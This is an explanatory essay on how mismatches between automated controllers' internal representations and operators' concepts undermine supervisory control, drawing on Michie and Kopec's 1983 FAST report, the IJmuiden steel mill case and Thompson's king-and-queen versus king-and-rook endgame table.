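# When automated systems and their operators use different concepts: how the mismatch arises and what it does to human control

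## What it means for a machine and its operator to use different concepts

Automatic controllers do much of the moment-to-moment work of running power stations, chemical plants and aircraft. The operator supervises such a system and must step in when it fails, so the operator has to understand, at least roughly, what the system is doing. Some systems work well but are very hard to follow, because they store and use knowledge in a form that has little to do with the concepts their operators think with. A 1983 report for the European Commission called this a mismatch between machine representations and human concepts. In *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) trace the worry to a 1982 paper by Donald Michie, a British researcher in artificial intelligence.

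### The control partnership

In a control partnership, a machine does part of a control task and a person supervises, corrects or replaces it. Engineers usually call the person's part supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* defines this as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically.

Hollnagel and Lind (1982) argue in *Self-Reference as a Problem in the Control of Complex Systems* that a large plant still needs a human operator because nobody can predict every way it might go wrong, so nobody can automate every response. The operator has to handle whatever the designers did not foresee. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, divides the operator's remaining work into two tasks: monitoring the automatic system to see that it is working correctly and, if it is not, either calling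 someone more experienced or taking over.

Before taking over from an automated system, an operator must judge whether it is working properly. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look at or look for. Even a skilled operator may not be able to make this judgement. If the owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, Bainbridge argues, no operator can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since it is unclear why human judgement should be strong enough to assess the computer's decisions if it was too weak for the original task.

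"Acceptable" has to mean acceptable by some standard, and the operator's only standard is the ideas they already have.

### Representation, concept and mental model

A representation is the form in which a system stores and uses knowledge, such as a table, a rule, or a pattern of activity in a neural network. The same knowledge can take several forms. For example, a system can look up square roots in a table or calculate them with a rule.

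One way to supply square roots is to keep a long table of them. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, describe how a schoolchild might make one. Because squaring a number is much easier than finding a root, the child squares every number that anyone is likely to need, lists the results in order, and then looks up a square to find its root. The entry for 1,369 is 37. Another way is to calculate the root by improving a guess. If the first guess is 40, dividing 1,369 by 40 gives 34.225. The guess was too big, so the quotient is too small, and the true root lies between them. Their average, 37.1125, becomes the next guess, and repeating the steps gives 37.0002, which is close enough for most purposes.

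The table and the worked method both give 37. The table is much quicker to use, but a person who wants to know why the answer is 37 will find only that 37 is listed next to 1,369. The worked method gives a reason for each step, so someone who distrusts the result can go back through the steps and find the one that went wrong. The example slightly overstates the problem, because anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, and learning how the child made the table fully explains its entries. Plant operators seldom have such an easy check, and Michie and Johnston doubt that knowing how the entries were produced would help users understand much more when the problem is hard.

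Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined this difference precisely in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*. Two representations are informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other with nothing lost. They are computationally equivalent if a user can extract the same information from each with about the same amount of computation. Simon gives the example of a rectangle twice as long as it is high, with a vertical line that cuts it into two squares and a diagonal that runs from corner to corner. To find out whether the two lines cross inside the rectangle, a person can prove that they do from the axioms of geometry, assign coordinates and solve a pair of equations (with a height of 1, the lines x = 1 and y = 1 − x/2 meet halfway up), or draw the figure and look. All three representations hold the same information, but the drawing is by far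 the easiest for people to use.

How easy something is to read depends as much on the reader as on the thing itself. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, describe people who read Russian fluently in Cyrillic letters and English fluently in Roman ones, but struggle with Russian in Roman letters. They know the language and the alphabet but lack practice in recognising Russian words in Roman letters.

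A concept is a category or idea that a person uses to sort situations, explain them and decide what to do. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what concepts are made of, but most would accept something close to this description. *Concepts* (Shea, 2024) treats them as elements of deliberate thought, which people use to organise information, draw inferences and plan. Shea also notes that some categories sort things without being concepts in this sense. For example, English speakers hear "r" and "l" as different sounds even if they have no idea of the two sounds that they could reason with, so a category can work well for sorting and still be useless for explanation.

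A mental model is the operator's picture of how the system works and what it will do next. Norman (1989) writes in *The "Problem" of Automation* that people build this model from what the system shows them, from its surroundings and from their instructions, and that they can update it only through feedback. After a field study of eight operators at petrochemical control panels, ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* widened its definition of a mental model to include how the system fails and which workarounds exist.

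An operator builds this picture out of concepts, so it cannot include a distinction the operator has no concept for. Representation mismatch is a lack of correspondence between what a machine's decision depends on and the concepts its operator has. A difference in how information is stored does not create a mismatch by itself. A digital thermostat stores temperatures in binary, which householders don't read, but it doesn't mislead them because its decision depends on whether the room is colder than the setting, a concept they already have. Baskar and colleagues similarly read Michie as allowing a system any internal form, provided it can communicate its "how" and "why" within the human window, Michie's name for the range of memory use and computation within which a person can follow a program's reasoning.

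### Four reasons for not understanding a machine

Suppose a computer runs a heating plant for part of a town. One evening it closes a valve that the operator expected to stay open, and the operator cannot see why. There are at least four possible explanations.

In the simplest case, the panel does not show the relevant state. For example, pressure in a line passes a limit that the operator knows, but no dial or message reports it. Norman, a cognitive scientist, thinks this lack of feedback is the main problem with automation. He imagines a captain handing over the aircraft, once to an autopilot and once to the first officer. If the aircraft starts pulling to one side, the first officer will soon mention having to correct more and more, while the autopilot will make the corrections without reporting them. Bainbridge describes the same effect in process plants, where automatic control can "camouflage"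 a failure by working against it until the trend is beyond control. The operators in these cases have the concepts they need but lack information. If Norman is right, better feedback would fix most of the trouble with automation, and representation mismatch would explain little of it.

A panel may also show more than a person can take in, as when the pressure reading is one of several hundred and half of them are flashing. Norman blames alarms that each monitor one instrument and sound at one threshold. Hollnagel and Lind describe operators who must work back from thousands of individual alarms to a single fault, with no help in connecting them. They compare the job to repairing a watch, where the repairer must understand the watch as moving parts, as mechanisms that coordinate those parts, and as a device for telling the time. The usual control panel showed the state of the parts, and the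 operator had to infer the rest. In the 1980s, writers often used "mismatch" in a wider sense that included this overload. Michie and Johnston group a flood of alarms with a program that can justify its move only by printing out the million positions it examined, arguing that neither gives information on a human scale.

In the third case, the only one that is representation mismatch in the strict sense, the operator lacks the category on which the decision depends. No single reading at the heating plant is out of range. The computer closed the valve because forty readings, taken together, fell into a region where its table or its training associates closing with good results, and that region has no name. The panel could display all forty numbers correctly, and the operator still wouldn't understand why the valve closed, however long they looked. A milder version of this mismatch occurs between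 chess players. An expert sees an open file, a clear line of squares running toward the opponent's side. A beginner, as Larkin and Simon describe it, may see only some empty squares, even though nothing is hidden and there is not much to take in.

The remaining possibility is that something has broken and the display is wrong. The pressure gauge has stuck at a high value, and the computer has closed the valve in response to high pressure that does not exist. The computer and the operator use the same concept of high pressure and would respond to it in the same way. Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm system itself stops working, and doubts that an operator will after watching it work properly for months. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge advises that automatic systems should fail obviously.

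Real cases mix these problems. A stuck gauge can set off a hundred alarms, so that one false reading also causes overload. Overload can also become a mismatch of concepts. If a decision has no true explanation shorter than the million positions behind it, the operator can't understand it by finding the important line in a long printout.

### A test for telling them apart

We can sort most cases by asking whether the machine's reason could have been stated in the operator's terms, and whether stating it that way would have changed what the operator did.

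When the panel merely failed to show the pressure, a short sentence saying that the valve closed because pressure in this line passed its limit would have been enough. The same sentence would have helped the operator facing several hundred readings. With the stuck gauge, it would have repeated a false reading and only confirmed the mistake. For the region with no name, no short sentence would be enough, because the explanation would have to list forty numbers.

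The reason given to the operator must also be the true one. The panel could display a message that the valve closes "on account of low demand", which might be right on most evenings because demand happens to be low when the forty readings fall in that region. The operator would feel better informed, but would be wrong about the valve on evenings when the two didn't coincide, which is when knowing the true reason matters.

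A mismatch contributed to an error only if the statement would have changed what happened. If the operator had four seconds to act, or standing orders to reopen the valve whatever the computer did, the missing concept made no difference. This part of the test is speculative. Where no statement was possible, one has to guess what an operator who had the missing concept would have done.

An operator and a machine can disagree while using the same concepts, and their disagreement may show that they do. Baskar and colleagues propose three signs that a machine's explanation is intelligible to a person: the person confirms it, refutes it, or performs better with it. In one of their examples, a system for reading chest X-rays reported that an image did not show Covid-19, giving among its reasons a low probability of air-space opacification (cloudy patches where the lung should hold air). A senior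 radiologist objected that it had missed such a patch in the right upper lobe. Michie and Johnston wanted systems designed to allow this kind of objection, so that decisions are "not only scrutable but refutable". A refutable decision comes with reasons or evidence that a person can check and reject.

The phrase "the operator's terms" is the imprecise part of the test. Baskar and colleagues stress that intelligibility depends on the particular human and the particular machine, and Larkin and Simon think people can come to recognise things in an unfamiliar representation, though only after a great deal of learning. An engineer who helped design the plant might have a name for that region of forty readings, but the test concerns the people who were on shift.

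### Why it matters most when conditions are abnormal

On an ordinary evening the houses are warm, and the heating operator doesn't need to know the computer's reasons. Michie and Johnston concede that people have used opaque programs for simpler tasks without ill effects, and that a project director whose scheduling program does the job better has little urge to ask how it works. The operator can even predict the computer quite well, because on ordinary evenings the nameless region and the operator's own idea of "a mild night" tend to pick out the same situations. The operator's mental model can therefore work even if the two ideas are different.

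In unusual conditions, the computer's concepts and the operator's can lead to different actions. If the computer does something strange, the operator may be unable to tell from the panel whether it is responding correctly to a strange situation or starting to malfunction. Michie and Johnston write that the people around such a machine will struggle to know what to do, or even to be sure that anything has gone wrong. Bainbridge notes that an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its decisions to find where the disagreement starts. Bainbridge also reports that operators of manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in a hurry doesn't have that time.

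Abnormal conditions also bring out the other three problems. Alarms multiply, parts fail, and the state that matters turns out to be one the display doesn't show. An operator's confusion during an emergency is therefore weak evidence of representation mismatch until someone has checked whether a plain statement of the pressure would have cleared up the confusion.

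## The 1983 European report and its argument

### FAST and its ninth report

In the late 1970s the European Commission set up the Forecasting and Assessment in Science and Technology (FAST) programme. FAST commissioned studies of how new technology might change European society over the long term, to help the Commission decide what research to fund.

*Mismatch between machine representations and human concepts: dangers and remedies* appeared in 1983 as the ninth report in the FAST series (EUR 8426). A library catalogue lists only Donald Michie as its author, but in the notes to *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston credit it to both Danny Kopec, a computer scientist and international chess master, and Michie. According to those notes, Kopec and Michie analyse the social dangers of extending "brute force" computing to complex human affairs, review the accident at the Three Mile Island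 nuclear plant and other cases, and propose remedies.

Copies of the report are scarce, and Japan's shared catalogue of academic libraries records only one. The steps and remedies described below come from *The Creative Computer* (1984), a separate book for general readers that is much easier to find and sets out Michie's argument as it stood at the time. Kopec and Michie may have argued some of these points differently in the report.

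Parts of the book had already appeared in *Computer Weekly* and in a 1980 collection on microelectronics. Its central term, "conceptual interface", also appears in the title of Michie's *Problems of the Conceptual Interface Between Machine and Human Problem-Solvers* (1980). Michie used the term for a way for a person and a machine to share knowledge in the form of concepts.

### From complexity to late intervention

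Michie and Johnston write that for about twelve thousand years, technology gave people more understanding and control of their surroundings but also made those surroundings more complicated. They therefore think comprehension should be measured relative to complexity. If comprehension doubles while complexity triples, people understand more than before, but the ratio of comprehension to complexity falls by a third. Michie and Johnston believed that complexity had begun to outgrow comprehension in the industrial countries during the previous decade, and they blamed this for much of the period's economic stagnation.

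This is the weakest part of the argument. The report gives no units for comprehension or complexity, so nobody can check when one overtook the other. Its evidence is that fewer people were producing things and more were keeping track of what was going on, but that could also happen in an economy that was getting better at producing things. The stagnation also had other likely causes, including two large rises in the price of oil.

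Michie and Johnston give more useful figures elsewhere in the book, where they predict a shortage of software. Between 1955 and 1985, the computing power that a given sum could buy was expected to grow a millionfold, while programmers' productivity was expected to grow less than fourfold. These figures rest partly on a 1976 projection. They don't measure comprehension, but they show how much faster the machines were improving than the people who had to program them.

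Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, shared Michie's worry. *Good Data Going Bad*, a column about a television debate between the two men, summarises Weizenbaum's view that computer systems were already growing beyond human comprehension and would do so faster in future. Weizenbaum questioned whether people should pursue technology for its own sake, but Michie wanted more artificial intelligence, provided that it worked with human concepts.

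Michie and Johnston argue that it is a mistake to think efficiency is all that matters in a machine. To explain why someone might build a machine that its operators can't follow, they describe an imaginary engineer, the "technomorph", who points out that machines and brains are good at different things. A computer can examine a million chess positions and a grandmaster can't, so the technomorph sees no reason for the computer to copy the grandmaster's methods. Michie and Johnston concede that the technomorph is right about efficiency.

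Falling prices made the technomorph's approach more tempting. Memories that held a trillion bits (about 125 gigabytes, roughly what an ordinary phone holds today) already existed in 1984, and Michie and Johnston expected people to fill them with ready-made answers to difficult problems. They worried less about the self-improving "ultra-intelligent machine" that other writers had predicted than about an "ultra-clever" one, tuned under economic pressure to do its job well but in ways people could not understand. They expected the ultra-clever machine to come first.

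When a machine does something strange, its operator can err by overriding it when it was right or by leaving it alone when it was failing. An operator who can't find out why the machine acted as it did has to judge it mostly by its results, and bad results take time to appear. Michie and Johnston therefore expect the operator's intervention to be "too little and too late".

Their support for this step is uneven. They describe two chess masters who could not beat a program that played from a table, and they imagine supervisors having the same trouble with planned air traffic control computers. They also cite false missile alerts, although by their own account these came from an exercise tape, a failed chip and a deliberate test. Bainbridge raised a similar concern a year before the book came out, without any theory of economic decline, noting that the operator's contribution may become more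 crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. The concern about operators can therefore be valid even if the claims about the wider economy are wrong.

Michie and Johnston conclude that "performance must be sacrificed for the sake of transparency". They think society can afford this because machines, unlike people, keep getting cheaper. Even if a program that reasons in human concepts needs ten times as much computing, the extra computing will soon cost very little.

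Sacrificing performance for transparency works when the only loss is computing time. It works less well when the transparent program gives worse answers, as one of Michie and Johnston's own examples suggests. Doctors had a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that could not explain its conclusions, and they kept using it only under pressure from higher authority, even though it could save lives. Michie and Johnston take this as evidence that clinicians cannot feel confident in a black box. But if a program that explained its conclusions missed more cases of appendicitis, patients would be harmed even if doctors had more confidence in it. Whether transparency reduces accuracy has to be determined for each task, and Michie and Johnston don't determine it for this one.

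### The steel mill at IJmuiden

A steel mill is the case that best fits the argument. In 1975 the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens installed a highly automated hot-strip mill at IJmuiden to roll hot slabs of steel into long, thin strip. The managers expected productivity to rise, but output fell. They called in consultants from the British Steel Corporation, who blamed the design of the interface between the machine and its operators.

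Michie and Johnston quote Hedley Voysey's summary of the consultants' findings, published in *New Scientist* in August 1977. The operators did not fully understand the control theory behind the computer's programs, and they became so unsure of themselves that they sometimes left the control cabins, or "pulpits", unattended. They generally practised "standing well back" and stepped in only when something was very clearly going wrong. Because they stepped in late, productivity dropped below that of plants with traditional controls.

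The designers had also enclosed the path of the strip, so the operators could not see the steel they were supposed to be working on. The consultants wanted to put the operators in closer touch with the process and to give them displays that would help them understand the automation's decisions as well as show the state of the process.

*A history of real-time industrial process control* (Van den Ende, 1995) describes how Hoogovens controlled its processes by intuition before the Second World War, and later used special slide rules and built several analogue computers before it turned to digital ones. A person using a slide rule does each step of the calculation and decides what to do with the answer, but in the 1975 mill the computer did both.

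Much of the trouble sounds like missing information rather than representation mismatch in the strict sense. An operator who cannot see the strip lacks the most direct evidence of how the rolling is going, and a window or camera would have restored it. Voysey's summary mentions neither a flood of alarms nor false readings, but it is short and may leave out other faults in the new mill.

The operators' trouble with control theory comes closer to a mismatch. Suppose the computer set the gap between the rollers by predicting how hard each slab would push back, while the operators judged the work by how the strip looked. They would sometimes see the gap change for no apparent reason. But an engineer could have explained briefly that the slab was cooler and would push back harder, so the computer had narrowed the gap to compensate. The consultants evidently thought such explanations were possible,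 since displays that explained decisions would otherwise have been pointless. The operators may have lacked some of the computer's concepts, but they could probably have learned them, whereas training could not have supplied a name for the heating plant's region of forty readings.

An explanation would probably have changed what the operators did. They held back because they were unsure, and the complaint that they intervened late implies they had time to intervene earlier. The IJmuiden mill is therefore good evidence that operators hesitate when they don't understand an automated system, but much weaker evidence that machines use concepts people can't grasp.

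The size of the mill's loss is also hard to judge. Michie and Johnston give no figures, and demand for European steel collapsed in 1975, so a fall in output is weak evidence by itself. The comparison with traditionally controlled plants is stronger evidence, though a new mill may also lag behind old ones while its staff get used to it.

### Soft automation, refutable decisions and certificates

Michie and Johnston call their main remedy "soft automation". Designers would build a control system around human concepts from the start, even if another design made better use of the machine. Adding an explanation screen at the end would not be enough. They compare a user-friendly front end on a very complex system to handing out powerful telescopes in Dover to people who want to look at the Eiffel Tower. The curve of the earth blocks the view, however powerful the telescope. Similarly, a better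 display can't reveal a program's goals and categories if the program has none that a person would recognise.

Michie and Johnston's model was the rule-based expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. One such program, Mycin, advised doctors on treating infections and could answer "How did you work that out?" Michie and Johnston wanted factories to be equally open. They suggested that robots working together should signal to one another in synthesised speech, so that human supervisors could hear what was going on. Researchers at Edinburgh had shown that this was feasible. The speech would help only if the robots' messages were about things the supervisors had concepts for.

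They wanted to require soft automation for only two kinds of problem. Some problems are so difficult that a person and a machine have to solve them together, and the person can't contribute without following the machine's reasoning. Others may be easier but put lives or the economy at stake, so someone has to be able to catch a mistake. A program that schedules deliveries of office paper would probably fall into neither group.

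Michie and Johnston also insist that decisions be refutable, which requires more than explaining them. An operator might understand the statement "pressure in this line is too high" but have no second gauge to check it against. To refute the decision, the operator needs independent evidence, enough time to examine it and the authority to act on it. Soft automation can supply an intelligible statement, but the plant's owners have to provide the evidence, time and authority.

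Their last proposal is certification. They imagine that authorities might one day demand "certificates of humanoid mentality" before entrusting certain responsible tasks to machines. They compare this with cars, which society first judged on whether they worked reliably and later also on whether they made an intolerable noise or gave off poisonous fumes. If nobody could follow the strategies of a computer system on which large numbers of people depended, an authority might similarly refuse it a certificate, even if it worked.

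It is hard to decide what would count as passing an inspection for intelligibility. An inspector can measure exhaust fumes with an instrument, but there was no agreed instrument for intelligibility, and Michie and Johnston do not propose one. One relevant test would be to give operators the system's explanations and see whether they caught more of its planted errors. But the inspector would still have to choose which operators to test, and the most important errors may be ones nobody thought to plant.

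### What later writers made of it

FAST published a report on cognitive science in 1987, so it kept some interest in how people think. But there is little evidence that Kopec and Michie's report directly changed how engineers designed control systems.

Control engineers were moving in a similar direction anyway. Martin, Kivinen and colleagues (1991), in *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors*, argue that automation for realistically complex settings should rest on an understanding of all the factors in their title. Their aim is broader than Michie's, since an engineer could follow their advice by changing the staffing or training at a plant without changing how the computer represents the problem. Vlaanderen's *The Mismatch Between Human and Machine Knowledge* (1994) also uses the word "mismatch", in this case about knowledge engineering,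 the work of getting specialists' knowledge into programs.

Kopec returned to the subject more than twenty years later in *Failures in complex systems* (Kopec and Tamang, 2007), a paper for computer science teachers. He and Tamang argue that keeping our interactions with computers under control matters more as human life comes to depend on them, and give the examples of machines that perform remote surgery or find buried landmines.

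Kumar, Raghu and Kumar (2013), in *A Domestic Case Studies Probability to Overcome Software Failures*, open their abstract with almost the same sentences as Kopec and Tamang. They attribute the failure to design safety-critical systems to a mismatch between the technology and its operator, at a "syntactic" and a "semantic" level. They write that if the semantic structure of a system's knowledge is wrong, no amount of technology can correct it. Michie and Johnston similarly complain that designers don't make a program understandable by sprinkling "syntactic sugar" on it.

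Their cases are of a different kind, however. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because some of the software used imperial units where the navigators expected metric ones. The first Ariane 5 rocket exploded after a program tried to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and operators sometimes repeated an overdose because the display indicated no dose.

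None of these is representation mismatch in the strict sense. The Mars navigators knew what metric and imperial units were, and one sentence about the units could have saved the spacecraft. The Therac-25 operators knew what a dose was, but the display was wrong. Kumar and colleagues also use "semantic mismatch" for errors in a system's requirements, where the software does what its designers specified but the specification is unsafe. If the term covers all of these, it covers most ways software can go wrong and no longer distinguishes the danger that interested Michie.

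The report ends with a list of open questions, including whether programmers should need certification. Michie and Johnston wanted to certify the systems. Certifying programmers would not replace certifying systems, because a well-qualified programmer can still write a program that no operator can follow.

### The forecast for the 1990s

Michie and Johnston had little doubt that if technologists kept designing computers as they did in 1984, the machines of the 1990s would become unusable, "uncontrollable and demoralizing". Instead, computers spread through offices and homes that decade, and many people who had never used one began to use one every day.

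The forecast was conditional on designers not taking the advice, and for the most part they didn't take it. Michie and Johnston had placed some hope in Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government plan for computers that would reason, understand speech and have a conceptual interface at their centre. The project ended in the early 1990s without displacing conventional computers, and rule-based expert systems went out of fashion around the same time. Much of what made computers easier to use came from front-end features such as windows, icons and menus, which Michie and Johnston had thought would not be enough.

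They seem to have assumed that people can't use what they don't understand. But people can use a very complicated system if it behaves predictably and someone else can repair it when it doesn't. According to Kumar and colleagues, a software fault in January 1990 caused malfunctions at 114 of AT&T's switching centres in the United States and left 65 million calls unconnected. Callers had never needed to understand the switches, and they went back to making calls once engineers had dealt with the fault.

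Unlike callers, operators have to act when the system stops behaving predictably. The prediction that opaque computers would become useless to everyone failed in the 1990s, but the much narrower claim that an operator who can't follow a machine will intervene late or wrongly was not refuted. Michie and Johnston also imagined city computer networks in 2010 that were smarter than people at most tasks and bargained with one another, which was too early.

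The steelworks at IJmuiden still uses computers to improve its processes. Hoogovens merged with British Steel, whose consultants had criticised the Hoogovens mill, to form the Corus Group. Partnership on AI's *Tata Steel Europe* recounts that the Indian company Tata Steel bought Corus in 2007. Tata Steel later began a programme to bring machine learning and other data analysis into the plant's operations.

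Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies how companies use AI, reports good results in its *Tata Steel Brief* (2019). By the company's assessment, the programme raised earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation by about 13 percent without changing the number of production staff, and it paid for itself within one to two years. Project managers held "office hours" to discuss the models with plant operators, which could also have helped the 1975 operators. It is hard to know how much these sessions helped, because Partnership on AI interviewed executives, plant managers, project managers and data scientists for its *Case Study Tata Steel* (2019), but no plant operators.

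## Why a correct program can be impossible to follow

Artificial intelligence researchers once used chess as a test problem because it was small enough to fit in a computer and hard enough to be interesting. Michie and Johnston's main example of an incomprehensible program played the chess ending with king and queen against king and rook. It played its side perfectly, but nobody could explain its moves.

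### Thompson's table

Chess players have known since the eighteenth century that a king and queen beat a king and rook, apart from a few unusual positions. The winner usually attacks the king and rook at the same time, takes the rook, and then easily checkmates the lone king. In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented a program that played this ending at a conference in Toronto. He had used a computer to work out the best move in every possible position and stored the answers in a table of about four million entries, without giving the program any strategy.

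The size of the table depends on the number of possible positions. Four pieces on 64 squares can stand in 64⁴ ways, or about 16.8 million. Without pawns, the eight ways of turning or reflecting the board are equivalent, which leaves about two million different arrangements. Either side may be about to move, so the total is about four million. John McCarthy, another early researcher in artificial intelligence, did most of this calculation in *Notes on Queen and King vs. Rook and King* (1980). He thought a table was reasonable because there were apparently too many possible lines of play to search.

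Thompson built the table backwards, from the end of the game. Computer scientists call this retrograde analysis. If White has the queen, it works like this:

1. Mark every finished position, in which White has just given checkmate or safely taken the rook.
2. Look at the positions where it is White's turn. If at least one move leads to a finished position, mark the position "won in one" and store that move.
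3. Look at the positions where it is Black's turn. Mark a position as lost only if every legal move leads to a position already marked as won for White, and store the move that delays the loss longest.
4. Go back to White's unmarked positions. If a move leads to one of Black's newly marked losses, the position is "won in two". Keep alternating between the two sides and counting upwards.
5. Stop when a full round marks nothing new. White cannot force a win from any position that is still unmarked.

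The computer marks a position with Black to move as lost only when every Black move loses, whereas White needs just one winning move. Suppose Black has twelve legal moves, and eleven of them lead to positions that White wins in eight moves or fewer. The position stays unmarked until the computer finds that the twelfth also loses, perhaps in nine moves. It then stores that twelfth move. In this ending the count stops at 31, so White can win the rook or give checkmate within 31 moves from any winning position.

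The procedure uses only the rules of chess. No step depends on whether a king is near the edge of the board or whether one piece protects another. Anyone who follows the five steps knows how every entry got into the table and can be confident that it is correct, but still doesn't know what makes any particular move good.

### "It's in the table"

At the conference, Thompson invited Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, to take the queen against the program. According to Michie and Johnston, masters could ordinarily count on winning this ending against anyone. Berliner and Day tried many times and could not win, although every position they faced was winning.

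The program defended in ways that looked like mistakes. Players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending, because the rook needs the king's protection from the queen. The program repeatedly separated them when that would delay defeat the longest. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind this, but the answer was always "It's in the table," because Thompson could not explain the moves and the program produced no explanations.

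A slightly better answer was possible. If moving the rook away loses in 23 moves and keeping it beside the king loses in 20, "it lasts three moves longer" is a true reason that any chess player can understand. But the player will want to know why it lasts longer, and the table can only support an answer that lists everything White could try and how Black should respond. Even if White had only two moves worth considering at each turn, twenty turns would produce about a million lines of play. Berliner and Day wanted something between a single number and a million lines, such as the advice that White must now drive the enemy king to the edge.

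*One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) uses Thompson's table to argue that refuting an explanation is a sign that a person has understood it. A chess player who is told only that a move is "in the table" has nothing to refute. The masters' own rule could be refuted, and the program's games did so by showing positions where a king and rook survive longer when separated.

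Michie and Johnston imagine a chemist who looks up an unknown compound in a large table and learns what it is but not why. The chemist will be exasperated, but might also be provoked into working out a theory that explains the answer. They worry more about tables that pair situations with actions, as Thompson's did. In their example, two supervisors of an automatic system in a factory, a transport network or a defence installation have to decide whether it has broken down after it does something that looks as wrong as separating the king and rook. When they consult the system, it gives the same answer every time, as Socrates complained that books do.

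The chess story supports part of this by showing that a perfect move can look like a blunder to an expert, so a supervisor can't safely treat a strange action as a sign of failure. But Berliner and Day were the program's opponents, so they never had to decide whether it was working or whether to take over. The story is also an anecdote. Michie and Johnston do not report how many games the two men played or how long they had for each move, and neither man seems to have prepared.

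### Too little reason and too much

A program can also play chess by searching. It tries each possible move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, building a tree of future positions. Thompson's machine, Belle, played most of its chess this way and examined several million positions before each move. Michie and Johnston estimated that it could beat 499 out of every 500 players.

Unlike a table, a search program can provide a full explanation, but only as an unusable printout of every position it examined. Michie and Johnston call the table too "shallow" because it gives too little information, and the search too "deep" because it gives too much.

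A table also needs a very large memory and hardly any calculation, while a search needs a great deal of calculation and little memory. The human window is the narrow band between them, where a program uses about as much memory and calculation as a person could. A program's position on this scale doesn't determine how well it plays, and both of Thompson's programs played very well from outside the window.

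Michie and Johnston list estimates of human capacity from psychological research to show how narrow the window is. A person can take in about 30 bits of information a second through any one channel, such as reading. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and 30 bits are enough to pick one photograph out of a billion. A person doing mental work can make about 18 discriminations a second and hold about 7 items in short-term memory. Michie and Johnston put the likely error in these estimates at around 50 percent.

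To work out how long a person would need to read the whole table, we first need its size in bits. Identifying one position among four million takes 22 bits, because 2²² is about 4.2 million. Identifying one move among 32, which is about as many as a player has in this ending, takes another five. Each entry therefore holds about 27 bits, and the whole table holds about 108 million.

| What the person has to get through | Amount | Rate | Time without a break |
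|---|---|---|---|
| One entry in the table | 27 bits | 30 bits a second | about 1 second |
| The whole table | 108 million bits | 30 bits a second | about 42 days |
| A search tree of a million positions | 1 million discriminations | 18 a second | about 15 hours |
| A search tree of 100 million positions | 100 million discriminations | 18 a second | about 64 days |

The 15 hours would explain only one move.

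Most of the assumptions behind these times make them too short. They assume that the reader never sleeps or loses concentration, that the entries are written as compactly as possible, and that each position in the tree takes only one discrimination, although judging a chess position takes many. One assumption makes the time for the table too long. If the entries came in a fixed order, the reader could skip the 22 bits that identify each position and read the table in about eight days. If the human rates are off by 50 percent, the table would take between 28 and 83 days and the million-position tree between 10 and 31 hours. All of these times are far too long for someone who has to decide whether to take over a plant.

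The time a person has is a more useful starting point. In three minutes, an operator could read about 5,400 bits, or 200 entries of Thompson's table, and make about 3,200 discriminations. If an explanation requires more than this, the operator will not finish it in time.

Michie and Johnston estimate that a person can store about ten billion bits in long-term memory by the age of 50, and the table would take up only about 1 percent of that. By these figures, someone could in principle memorize the whole table and play perfectly from it but, like Thompson's program, would not understand the ending.

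The limit of seven items matters more. To notice what a thousand entries have in common, a person has to compare them, but can hold only a few in mind at once. Concepts help because a single one can cover many entries. A player who thinks "the king is stuck on the edge" has described thousands of positions using one of the seven places. Michie and Johnston similarly say that people who are exceptionally good at mental arithmetic aren't especially fast at calculating, but are good at finding a plan that makes the calculation easy.

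Making the table smaller does not necessarily make it simple enough for people to understand. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes early attempts to have a computer learn decision trees for chess endings. A decision tree sorts positions using a series of questions about them. Although researchers had chosen the board features that the questions could use, the trees were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them.

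### Should the machine care what people can follow?

The technomorph, the imaginary engineer who sees no reason for a computer to copy a grandmaster's methods, would find nothing wrong with Thompson's table, and this ending supports that view. People follow the rule against separating the two pieces because they can't look far enough ahead to see when they should break it. A program that obeyed the rule would have been easier for Berliner and Day to understand, but also easier for them to beat.

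Michie and Johnston reply that if people must work with a program, its design has to account for their small memories and slow calculation as well as the computer's limits. They agree with the technomorph that the best methods for machines and for people will diverge, but they draw the opposite conclusion. The more closely engineers fit a program to the computer, the less its operators will be able to follow it.

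I think the reply works for tasks that people and machines share, but carries little weight when a machine can do the task alone. Nobody has to take over from a chess program halfway through an endgame, so spectators who can't follow its moves are only left curious.

The reply also treats people's thinking as fixed. Michie and Johnston write that "people's mental structures cannot be changed", so the machines must change. The number of items people can hold in short-term memory may be fixed, but people can learn new concepts. A year after the Toronto conference, a grandmaster tried to learn enough to beat the table.

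### Walter Browne's two games

In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne agreed to take the queen against Belle, which defended with Thompson's table. Browne played two games from different positions, each 31 moves from winning the rook with perfect play, the maximum for this ending. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne had 19 moves to spare. Haworth's *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* compares each of his moves with the best one available.

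In the first game, Browne played almost perfectly for 16 moves and came within 16 moves of winning the rook. His next six moves were all imperfect and together wasted ten moves, which left him 20 moves away. By move 42 he had wasted 27 moves in all and could not have won the rook before move 58. He conceded the draw after 45 moves, according to DavidMMIX's annotations in *Browne v Belle*.

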